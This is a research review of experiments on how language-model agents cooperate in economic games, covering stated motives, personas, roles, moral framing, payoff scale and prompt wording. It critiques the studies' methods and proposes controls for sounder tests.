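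Huynh and colleagues tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero. The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording did not change the pattern. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan would pay more at each level of risk, yet they went on contributing about the same amount. The researchers call this behaviour a default, without making any claim about the reasoning behind it. A high cooperation rate under a group objective could come from the same kind of default, so it does not by itself show that a model is trying to maximise the group's result.

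### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

An earlier study tried to make agents protect a common resource by adding one line to their prompts. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in the GovSim fishing game and two equivalent games about grazing and pollution, with instructions worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of runs.

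The researchers then used universalisation, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Apart from two cases that already lasted the full 12 months, the statement raised survival by an average of four months. It also raised the average catch by 29 units, about a quarter of the maximum.

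The statement gives agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have to calculate, but does not tell them to care about the group. Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to the models' failure to foresee the long-term effects of their catches. A model's accuracy in choosing a sustainable catch in separate tests accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time, although generally stronger models would probably do better on both measures.

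*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per setting and tested additional models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama-3 models collapsed within two months without the statement and lasted all 12 with it. Two Llama-2 models collapsed after one month even with it. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months either way.

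GPT-4o's catch suggests that the statement works by telling agents the safe limit. Without it, the model fished too little, and each agent caught an average of 71 units out of a possible 120. With it, the average was 116. An appeal to restraint would not explain this increase. *Theory of Scene* omits the statement from its version of the game on the grounds that agents should produce this reasoning themselves.

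Newer models can still exhaust shared resources when they have only their own supply to protect. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 shared an energy reserve, each with the goal of maintaining its own electricity service. They preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet demand but overused it when regrowth was too slow. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply, so shortsightedness explains the collapse better than selfishness does. The agents were not instructed to preserve the reserve, so the experiment does not show whether a group objective or a stated limit would have prevented the collapse.

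## Group simulations with mixed motives

In most of the group experiments so far, every agent had the same instruction. Other studies mix agents with different motives and measure how the agents affect each other's play.

### How a partner's motive changes play

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into programs. Each program played every other program for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows how often GPT-4o's strategies cooperated.

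| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The cooperative and aggressive strategies differ by 74 percentage points against a cooperative partner, but by only 7 against an aggressive one. A researcher who tested only aggressive partners could conclude that the stated motive hardly mattered.

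Most of the cooperative and neutral programs cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat, so their reactions to partners were written into their code. The experiment shows what kind of strategy these models associate with each word, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would react if it had to choose every move itself.

Long and Teplica had language models play a two-player public goods game for 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. Each model had a collective, neutral or selfish prompt, and each pair of models played 100 games with each of the nine combinations of prompts. The researchers ran the full set twice, once telling each model that it faced another AI agent and once telling it, falsely, that it faced itself.

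Some models with a collective motive responded less to their partners. In a second experiment, where the models gave only a number without reasoning, GPT-4o with a collective or neutral prompt kept its contributions steady or raised them regardless of how Claude played. Qwen3 with a collective prompt, when told that it was playing against itself, kept contributing after a selfish Llama had cut back. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3 matched Llama's contributions. Llama defected in the last round whatever its motive.

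### The selfish pairs

The study's main table shows how much the average contribution, out of 10 points, changed when the researchers told the models that they were playing against themselves. These results are from the first experiment, for pairs with matching prompts.

| Model | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
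| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

One sentence in the results section states that selfish pairs contributed less when they believed they faced themselves. The table and the study's conclusion both show that they contributed more, so that sentence is probably a mistake.

The increase may come from a missing line in the prompt rather than from self-recognition. In the appendix, the selfish prompt for a model facing itself lacks the line "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff". If the models received the prompt as printed, they were playing with a neutral prompt, and the increase of 2 to 3 points mostly measures how much the selfish line had lowered their contributions. Consistent with this, pairs with neutral prompts barely changed when told that they faced themselves, and in the second experiment, where the printed prompts do contain a selfish line, the change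 for selfish pairs was between −0.6 and +0.5. That experiment also used different wording and did not remind models who their partner was, so the explanation is likely but not certain.

If it is right, the first experiment also accidentally measured how one agent's motive affects another's play. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, when given neutral prompts, each contributed 2.1 to 2.5 points more after the selfish line was removed from only their partner's prompt. In pairs where both prompts were neutral, the increase was about 0.5 points or less. Qwen3 contributed 1.1 points less, but its partner, Llama, had also reduced its contribution by 1.2 points.

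### From pairs to larger groups

Long and Teplica then put four copies of one model in a group, all with the same prompt, and kept the multiplier at 1.6. Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. An agent should contribute if its weight on each of the other players' payoffs is above 0.5, twice the threshold for two players.

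The threshold is higher still if the weight applies to the average payoff of the others, as some group studies define social value orientation. That average rises by only 0.4 points, so the weight must exceed 1.5, which is an angle of about 56 degrees, near the top of the prosocial range. An agent with a prosocial angle could therefore contribute everything in a pair and nothing in a group of four, and both choices would be consistent with its angle.

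Collective Qwen3 agents settled at contributing around 8 of their 10 points in these groups, while neutral Llama agents ended near zero. Collective Claude agents contributed up to 2.5 points more when told, this time truthfully, that they were playing with themselves. In pairs, the same statement had slightly lowered Claude's contributions, so the direction of its effect varies.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that agents in groups of three followed a selfish persona much more uniformly than a cooperative one. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large were told they would play ten rounds, and in each round every agent either put 10 points into a shared pool or kept them. With the selfish persona, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral contributed about 1% of the time and Claude about 2%. With the cooperative persona, some agents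 were still contributing late in the game while others kept their points.

A selfish agent in this game can follow its instruction without considering anyone else, but a cooperative agent has to decide whether to keep giving to free-riders. The payoffs may also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. For contributing to be worthwhile at these multipliers, an agent must value each other player's payoff at more than 0.86, 0.25 and 0.02 times its own, respectively. At the lowest multiplier, an agent with a moderately cooperative motive therefore has good reason to keep its points. Contributions did rise with the multiplier in all three models.

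### One selfish member

A group that only needs its contributions to reach a certain total can survive a selfish member if others make up the difference. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) studied this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* with Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers maintain a shared habitat. The habitat's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and random events can lower it further. Each round, players get 10 coins each, which they can spend on restoring health, at one health point per coin, or on resources that add to their own score. Players can also score with "dirty cards", which damage the habitat. If health reaches zero, nobody wins. Otherwise, the player with the highest score after nine rounds wins.

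Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers, with social value orientation (SVO) angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. Offsetting normal wear takes 5 coins per player each round. The most competitive player (−15 degrees) spent about 3 coins and the most altruistic (60 degrees) spent about 7, which made up for the competitive player's shortfall. The competitive player played a dirty card at 60% of its opportunities, compared with 20% for the altruistic player, and finished with an average of 10 points, compared with 4.

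The habitat survived in 81% of games, more often than in recent games among people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has a prosocial tendency that the angles do not fully override, or because the planning meeting before each round helped. Without the meeting, survival fell to 71%.

Self-interest could also explain part of it, since even a purely selfish player scores nothing if the habitat fails. Stronger wording had a larger effect than the angles. In a separate test, players described with adjectives such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian" spent only about 8 coins on health in a game, while the player at −15 degrees, at 3 coins a round, would spend 27 over nine rounds. If Gemini has a prosocial tendency, a blunter prompt seems to remove most of it.

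The prompts limit what the simulation can show about mixed motives. Every player, including the altruist, was instructed to "earn more points than the other players". A single model call also generated the entire planning meeting, with all five motives in its prompt, so no player had to infer from the others' behaviour who was selfish.

### Selfish leaders

When Slumbers and colleagues appointed one of the players as leader, the habitat survived less often when the leader had a higher angle. They suggest that selfish leaders used the role to get others to contribute, while altruistic leaders were already giving almost all they could. Having a leader did not help much overall. The habitat survived in about 83% of games when everyone knew who the leader was, compared with 81% without a leader. It survived in about 67% when only the leader knew, or when everyone except the leader knew.

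Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, got the opposite result in a version of the GovSim fishing game. The eight agents could take an average of 6.25 units each from a full stock of 100 and it would still recover. The leader wrote a policy that every agent read before choosing its catch. Leaders had an SVO category and angle, which their prompts told them to keep secret. The other agents had no assigned motive. The table gives the share of ten runs, under instructions to be truthful, in which the stock lasted all six cycles.

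| Model | No leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Selfish leaders did much more harm in the fishing game than in Port of Mars, probably because the fishing game's rules let one agent take most of the stock. In Port of Mars, a selfish leader can hurt the group mainly by keeping its own 10 coins.

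Gemini's competitive leader took about 65 units per cycle, leaving 35 for seven followers. The followers' sustainable shares of 6.25 units each totaled about 44, so the stock would have collapsed even if they had taken exactly those shares. GPT-4o's competitive leader took about 35. If its followers had taken their sustainable shares, more than 20 units would have remained to regrow, but the stock usually collapsed in the first cycle, so the followers must have overfished too. The leader's policy may have encouraged them, although GPT-4o groups without a leader also collapsed, after two cycles on average.

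In other runs, the group elected its leader each cycle. The four candidates were an altruist, a prosocial agent, an individualist and a competitive agent. Four agents without an assigned motive voted on the candidates' proposed policies. The competitive candidate often received no votes. It also took much less fish than a permanent competitive leader did.

| Model | Competitive agent's catch per cycle as permanent leader | As one of four candidates |
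|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 9.1 |

The competitive agent had the same kind of motive in both cases, but as a candidate it usually read a rival's policy before fishing, and the other candidates could criticise its catch. The experiment does not separate these two influences, but in either case the agent's surroundings would have restrained it without any change to the motive in its prompt.

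Faulkner and colleagues report that, across all the models and settings, groups with elections caught 55% more in total than groups without a leader and lasted more than twice as long. Elections were not better than a good permanent leader, though. GPT-4o groups caught 221 units under a permanent prosocial leader and 179 with elections. Voting helped because it usually kept competitive agents from becoming leader.

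### When selfishness pays

The competitive player in Port of Mars outscored the altruist because other players kept the habitat alive. Selfish agents do worse when they depend on each other for trade. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) gave three Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents 15 units each per round, with a different resource for each agent. A single unit is worth 1 point, a set of two different resources 4 points, and a set of all three 9 points. The agents negotiated and then decided separately what to send, so they could break their promises.

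Selfish agents sent less than they had promised more often than prosocial agents did. Selfish agents finished with 300 points on average, and prosocial agents with 343. Under the stated rules, agents would have 195 points after ten rounds if they never traded and 495 if they shared everything equally. The prosocial agents therefore achieved about half of the possible gain from trade, and the selfish agents about a third. The study appears to compare groups whose members all had the same motive, so it does not show how a selfish agent would do among prosocial ones.

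Wang and colleagues also found that trade with a partner fell by 97% after the partner broke a large promise. The agents had been instructed to "strictly reduce trade volumes with unreliable partners", so this was probably not spontaneous punishment.

Willis and colleagues tested which motives would spread if agents copied successful ones. They started with 12 players, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each player drew a new strategy of that type for every match. After each tournament, they picked one player with probability proportional to its score and replaced another, picked at random, with a copy of it. They repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude.

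With GPT-4o's strategies, an aggressive player earned 2.09 points per round against a cooperative player, who earned 1.55, but two cooperative players earned 3.00 each. In a population of 12 that began with four players of each of the three kinds, the aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs, well below its starting share of a third. When eight of the 12 began as aggressive, it took over in 66% of runs, close to its starting share of two-thirds, because players of all three kinds earn about 1.94 points per round in that population and selection favours none of them. Aggression gains an advantage only when more than two-thirds of the players are already aggressive.

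Claude's aggressive strategies did worse, taking over in 4% of runs when they started in equal numbers and 36% when they started in the majority. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies first, the aggressive ones cooperated more and earned 2.57 points against cooperative partners instead of 2.09. Random errors, which reversed one move in ten, also made an aggressive takeover more likely in most settings. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make exploitation harder to detect, because a partner cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate.

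Population size can also determine which behaviour spreads. In the 2026 collective-risk game, six players risk losing their savings if a common pool misses its target. The player that contributes least has a higher expected payoff than the rest of its group unless missing the target makes that loss certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among the five models they had tested. In a population of one six-player group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed an equal share when the risk was moderate or high. In the larger population, a low contributor can earn more than the other members of its group but less than members of groups that reach the target.

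### Responding to others or repeating an equal split

The five models in the collective-risk game were given no motive, and the standard prompt contained no stated goal. It contained two hints at an equal split, which is 2 units per player in each of the ten rounds. Four of the models contributed about that much at every level of risk above zero. Identical agents that follow the hints reach the target even if they ignore each other.

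To check, Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted partners. In some games, the partners never contributed. The model could then add at most 40 units towards a target of 120, so anything it gave was wasted. In others, the partners always contributed the maximum and reached the target without help. The model should contribute nothing in either case, but no model did so consistently. Two kept contributing after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. The models may have adjusted to their partners somewhat, but not enough to stop making pointless contributions.

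Long and Teplica's prompts don't suggest a particular contribution, which may be one reason some of their neutral models followed their partners more closely. The models and games also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A selfish motive made one of the five models, GPT-5.6 Luna, respond to the level of risk. When told that only its own payoff mattered, it contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, as a self-interested player might if it expected the others to contribute their shares. The same instruction did not produce this switch in the other four models.

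Groups that split the target exactly are also fragile. If five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth skips its last payment of 2, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the expected payoff of each of the five falls from 20 units to 2. Huynh and colleagues found that one partner that stopped contributing in the last round often caused such groups to fail, while groups that had paid more than necessary could still reach the target. The player that stops expects 2.2 units instead of 20. That is slightly more than its partners expect, which would satisfy a competitive motive, but a selfish agent that understood the game would have made the last payment.

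## Whether the effects survive changes of wording, payoff size, language and role

Most of the experiments described so far used English prompts and a single set of payoffs for each game. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 games to test whether changing a game's payoffs or language affects the gap between a cooperative persona and a selfish one. They found that the gap sometimes shrinks and sometimes changes sign.

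### Two personas at ten payoff scales

Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation, and were told it would last ten rounds. In the original version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Each prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither player was told the other's persona. With five models, ten factors, five languages, four pairings of personas and ten repeats, there were 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

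Multiplying the payoffs by a common factor changed cooperation rates in all five models, although in theory it should have no effect because the factor cancels out of the thresholds for cooperation. Grok 4.20 changed most, with cooperation rates between 27% and 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with rates between 37% and 45%. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok mostly cooperated more when the penalties were larger, while Qwen3-235B cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation, because the average varied by only 15 percentage points across the scales, while the typical model varied by 25.

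The payoff scale also changed the personas' effect on cooperation. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. The first column covers the factors 0.01 and 0.1, the only ones at which no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
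| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

With small penalties, the first five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini 3.5 followed the personas as expected. The switch was abrupt, with Claude's difference between personas going from −23 points at a factor of 0.1 to +21 at 0.25. The personas made no clear difference for GPT at the larger scales, and Qwen and Grok acted against them at every scale.

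The reversal at small scales occurred in five of the six models Han and colleagues tested. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the personas in the expected direction throughout. Han and colleagues report it in an appendix because Google had labelled it a preview, which could make the result impossible to reproduce, and they write that its results did not affect this decision.

The reversal is easy to miss in the overall cooperation rate. Gemini 3.5 cooperated 69% of the time at a factor of 0.1 and 77% at a factor of 1. Over the same change, cooperation rose from about 41% to 89% among cooperative agents and fell from about 98% to 65% among selfish agents. These rates are calculated from the overall averages and the differences between personas, given that half of the agents had each persona.

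The size of the payoffs in the prompt affected play from the first round, when a model had seen only the instructions. In that round, Grok's cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points across the payoff scales and Gemini 3.5's by 37. In later rounds, all five main models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so an early difference could persist. Because decisions within a game are linked in this way, the 200,000 decisions are not independent tests, and the researchers calculated their margins of error from whole games.

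### Why a persona might reverse

Across all ten scales, cooperative Qwen agents cooperated 7% of the time and selfish ones 80%. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that "cooperative" is ambiguous in the crime story, though they don't claim that this is the cause. Qwen and Grok may have taken the word to mean helping the police rather than the accomplice. This would explain why the cooperative agents defected, but it explains the selfish agents' cooperation less well. Defecting lowers a suspect's own penalty whatever the accomplice does, so a selfish suspect should defect on either reading.

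Confusion about whether high numbers are good or bad would explain both. Suppose a model treats the penalties as rewards. Option B, which counts as cooperation in this study, then gives 10 instead of 6 if the partner chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the partner chooses B. A selfish agent should therefore choose B, even though both players would get 6 instead of 2 if both chose A. The misread game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two actions swapped, so a model that followed its persona perfectly would appear to do the opposite. The study's checks confirm that the recorded penalties match the moves, but not that the models treated the penalties as losses, so this explanation remains possible.

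The Chinese and Arabic prompts make this mistake easy because they list the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. The mismatch comes from the templates of FAIRGAME, an earlier testing framework, and Han and colleagues kept it so that their prompts would match the published ones. It cannot explain all of the reversal, because the figures in the table average over five languages and two of them can contribute at most −40 points. For Qwen to reach −91 at the small scales, the English, French and Vietnamese prompts must have averaged −85 or lower. Claude's −22 and GPT's −14 are small enough that the two faulty templates alone could in principle have produced them.

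The crime story and the goal sentence stay the same at every scale, so neither explains by itself why Claude and Gemini 3.5 change direction. Han and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The story and the persona line may influence the models more or less as the penalties change. Small decimals are rare in text about rewards, and models split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. Companies also train their models differently, and a model may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to high stakes. Real stakes usually affect people only modestly, mostly when the sums are large relative to their income, so the models are probably not just copying a human response.

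The number of decimal places seems unlikely to explain the effect of payoff size. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scaling factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points. Small decimals may instead make it harder for some models to tell which outcomes are better, but nobody has tested this by asking them at each scale.

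Cooperation varied by language even where the goal sentence was sound. With the original penalties, GPT cooperated 86% of the time in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. The effect of scale also varied by language. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14% to 100% in English and from 39% to 77% in Chinese. These figures come from five prompts that may differ in more than language, so they are weak evidence about how models treat a language or culture in general.

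Three of the five main models are their developers' small, inexpensive versions, and Grok ran without reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering may make fewer mistakes about the penalties, so the size of the reversal may not carry over to them.

### Roles that compete with payoffs

Many prompts give an agent an occupation, which carries its own expectations. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) set up a game in which an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen each choose between a green action and a cheaper or more polluting one. It is a Nash equilibrium for all four to choose the green action in 41 scenarios, and for all four to choose the polluting one in the other 12. The researchers ran each scenario with and without the role descriptions, and with and without the payoff table, repeating each combination five times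 on four small open models, all released before 2025.

The table shows how often the four agents reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

| Model | Polluting scenarios, with roles | Polluting scenarios, without | Green scenarios, with roles | Green scenarios, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
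| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a role can override explicit payoffs. But the prompts without role descriptions instead told each agent to "choose an action based on the payoff information provided", and the appendix describes these prompts as asking for Nash equilibrium reasoning. Some of the 90-point difference for Qwen2.5-32B may therefore come from adding a payoff-based goal rather than from removing the role.

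The measure also overstates how much the roles determined the agents' choices. A group reaches the polluting equilibrium only if all four agents choose the polluting action, so one activist who campaigns is enough to prevent it. Even if each agent independently followed the payoffs 80% of the time, the whole group would do so in only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of games. In the polluting scenarios with roles and visible payoffs, none of the 240 games ended with four green choices either, so the groups were split between agents who followed the payoffs and agents who didn't. In one printed reply, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a role description chose to pollute because the payoff was higher. The description says the industrialist prefers profitability, so this agent's role and payoffs were hardly in conflict.

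The green scenarios help show how well the models can follow their payoffs. An agent that follows them correctly should also be able to reach a green equilibrium, but Qwen2.5-32B groups without roles reached one only 17% of the time. The payoff table, with 16 combinations of actions and four payoffs for each, may have been too complex for these models. Roles may have helped in the green scenarios simply by suggesting the right action.

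### Moral stories that compete with payoffs

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave the models no stated goal and changed the story around the game. Nine models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, each in a neutral version and in three business settings. In the first setting, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, competing AI developers can violate users' privacy. In the third, competing manufacturers can make a cleaning product less safe. The opponent was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the conditions, a player whose earnings fell below 20 in any month went bankrupt.

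| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings. GPT-4o's cooperation rose by 48 points, more than the 33-point gap between altruistic and competitive characters in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma with GPT-3.5. The games and models differ, but a story can matter as much as an assigned character. Some of the increase may not be due to morality, because the settings also add names, jobs and a relationship between the players. Cooperation was usually highest in the contract setting, and Backmann and colleagues suggest this is partly because the players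 there are partners rather than competitors.

The same moral obligation had very different effects in the two games. When its partner always reported zero earnings, GPT-4o still reported all of its own earnings in the public goods game, but it told the truth in only 7% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. With an honest partner, DeepSeek-R1 reported all of its earnings in the public goods game and none in the prisoner's dilemma.

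The payoffs don't explain this difference. In the public goods version of the contract, nothing multiplies the pool. Each unit an agent reports costs it half a unit and gives its partner half, so honesty is worthwhile only if the agent puts a weight above 1 on its partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, take a month in which the partners can earn 88 in total. Against an honest partner, honesty lowers the agent's earnings from 66 to 44 and raises the partner's from 22 to 44, so the threshold is again 1. Against a dishonest partner, it lowers the agent's earnings from 30 to 22 and raises the partner's from 30 to 66, so the threshold is about 0.22. An agent with a fixed concern for its partner should therefore be at least as honest in the prisoner's dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing the dishonest action as a numbered option makes it look legitimate.

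A sentence about bankruptcy could also outweigh the moral story. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude always respected privacy when its opponent did, but only 2% of the time when the prompt included the bankruptcy rule. If both players had respected privacy, Claude would have received 44 of the month's 88 customers, well above the bankruptcy limit of 20, although it could not know in the first round what its opponent would do.

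### Rewording the prompt

Backmann and colleagues also tested three paraphrases of two of their settings on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average, which they take as evidence that the models are highly consistent under rewording in these settings. But the test was easy to pass, because small changes in wording are more likely to matter when a model is close to indifferent. With the original wording, both models cooperated 100% of the time in the contract setting they chose, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 2% of the time in the privacy setting. Only GPT-4o in the privacy setting, at 75%, was not near 0% or 100%.

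Manoranjan and Gaikwad found more variation. Across seven versions of the role descriptions, a typical scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes. But one version added an instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff, and another turned the roles into crude stereotypes, so the comparison mixes changes of wording with changes of motive. Their statistical test compares the four models. One would also need to know how many different outcomes repeated runs of a single version produce before attributing the variation to wording.

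Long and Teplica reworded their public goods prompts after noticing that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the constant reminders of the rules, in one game calling a message the "SEVENTH reminder". Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed average contributions by up to 4.2 points out of 10 in the first experiment, but by at most 1.3 points in the reworded version.

The researchers also dropped the reminders and the request for reasoning, which could have weakened the effect. They changed the motive itself, too, from "collective welfare" to "mutual benefit". Even within the second experiment, the selfish instruction began with "Maximize" when the opponent was another AI and "Prioritize" when it was supposedly the model itself. The weaker effects therefore cannot be attributed to wording specifically. Separating the effects of the reminders, the request for reasoning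 and the new wording would require eight versions, one for each combination of old and new.

### Controls for a sound test

An experiment on stated motives should word each motive in several ways and run each version often enough to measure how much play varies by chance. It should also include games in which the model cooperates about half the time, so that a change of wording can either raise or lower cooperation.

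Identifying which instruction caused a difference requires a neutral condition. Han and colleagues used only the cooperative and selfish personas, so we cannot tell whether Gemini 3.5's reversal occurred because the selfish persona increased cooperation, the cooperative persona reduced it, or both. The neutral prompt should be about as long as the others and, unlike the prompts without roles in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's study, contain no objective.

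Swapping the option labels shows whether a model is responding to the payoffs or to the labels. In the payoff-scaling study, defection was always Option A, and cooperative Qwen agents chose A in 93% of their moves. If they still chose A with the labels swapped, their apparent defection would have been a preference for that label.

The payoffs should appear at several scales, including at least one where every number is below 1 and one where most are above 1. Testing the same game with rewards as well as penalties would catch models' confusion about which outcomes are better. Subtracting each penalty from 10 turns penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 into rewards of 10, 8, 4 and 0 without changing the thresholds for cooperation.

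Researchers should then check comprehension by asking the model which option gives the player the better result for each choice the partner might make, and which pair of choices is best for both. They should ask in a separate conversation, so that the questions don't influence play, and repeat the questions for every payoff scale and language. If a model answers wrongly, its strange response to a motive may be a misunderstanding of the game. Correct answers would not prove that it uses the payoffs, since several models in the collective-risk game identified the better plan and then didn't follow it.

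These controls multiply the number of games, but the cost is manageable with small models. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their study, including pilots and failed runs.

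## Models' answers about themselves compared with their play

Researchers can also leave the motive out of the prompt, ask a model what it values, and check whether its answer predicts its moves. If the model completes a questionnaire in one conversation and plays a game in another, any connection between its answers and its moves must come from a tendency it learned in training.

### The six-item test and the centipede game

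Saponara and colleagues gave the SVO test to the eight models that played their centipede game. Each of the six items offers nine divisions of points. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to these divisions and used them to calculate its average angle over all 531,441 possible sets of answers. They detected no relation between this angle and the average turn on which the game ended when the model played without a profile.

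The angles differed enough that play should differ too. The average angles all lay between about 8 and 37 degrees, which correspond to weights of roughly 0.14 and 0.75 on the other player's payoff. In the equal-split version, two players with the lower weight should end the game on the first turn, while two with the higher weight should pass every time.

However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest correlation. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this experiment would probably have missed one as weak as the 0.24 that Murphy and colleagues found among people.

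The instability of the scores is stronger evidence against treating them as fixed preferences. Reversing the order of the nine options lowered the angle on average, although the divisions themselves were the same. The angle fell for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but rose for GPT-5.4.

A habit of choosing options by position could produce such shifts. A model that always picked the first option would score about 30.5 degrees in the standard order, which counts as prosocial, and 14.7 degrees in the reversed order, which counts as individualist. A model that always picked the last option would show the opposite change. A weaker habit would move the score less but could still push a model across the 22.45-degree boundary between the two categories.

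The angle also tended to be higher when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Most models changed little, but GPT-5.4 went from a self-interested score to a prosocial one in the standard order. The two scores can be consistent, since a selfish person can expect other people to be generous, but a researcher has to decide which one should describe the model.

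Assigning scores to the same models did change their play in an orderly way. But when a model chooses its move, the prompt includes the assigned profile but not the model's own test answers.

### Fifteen tests and three games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared many more choices from Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models first completed fifteen sets of choices, including SVO-style divisions of points and donations to environmental causes. They then played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game, each in 500 scenarios lasting one to five rounds. The prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the model did not have to guess the partner's moves. Moves also changed an environmental score that did not count towards either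 player's earnings.

A move that looks selfish may be a mistake. The researchers therefore estimated each model's preferences together with its tendencies to look only one round ahead, give later rounds less weight, repeat its last move or choose at random. The part of their formula that concerns the two players' earnings is

(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff,

with separate terms for inequality and the environment. Dividing by 1 − *a* gives the earlier weighted sum, with *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*).

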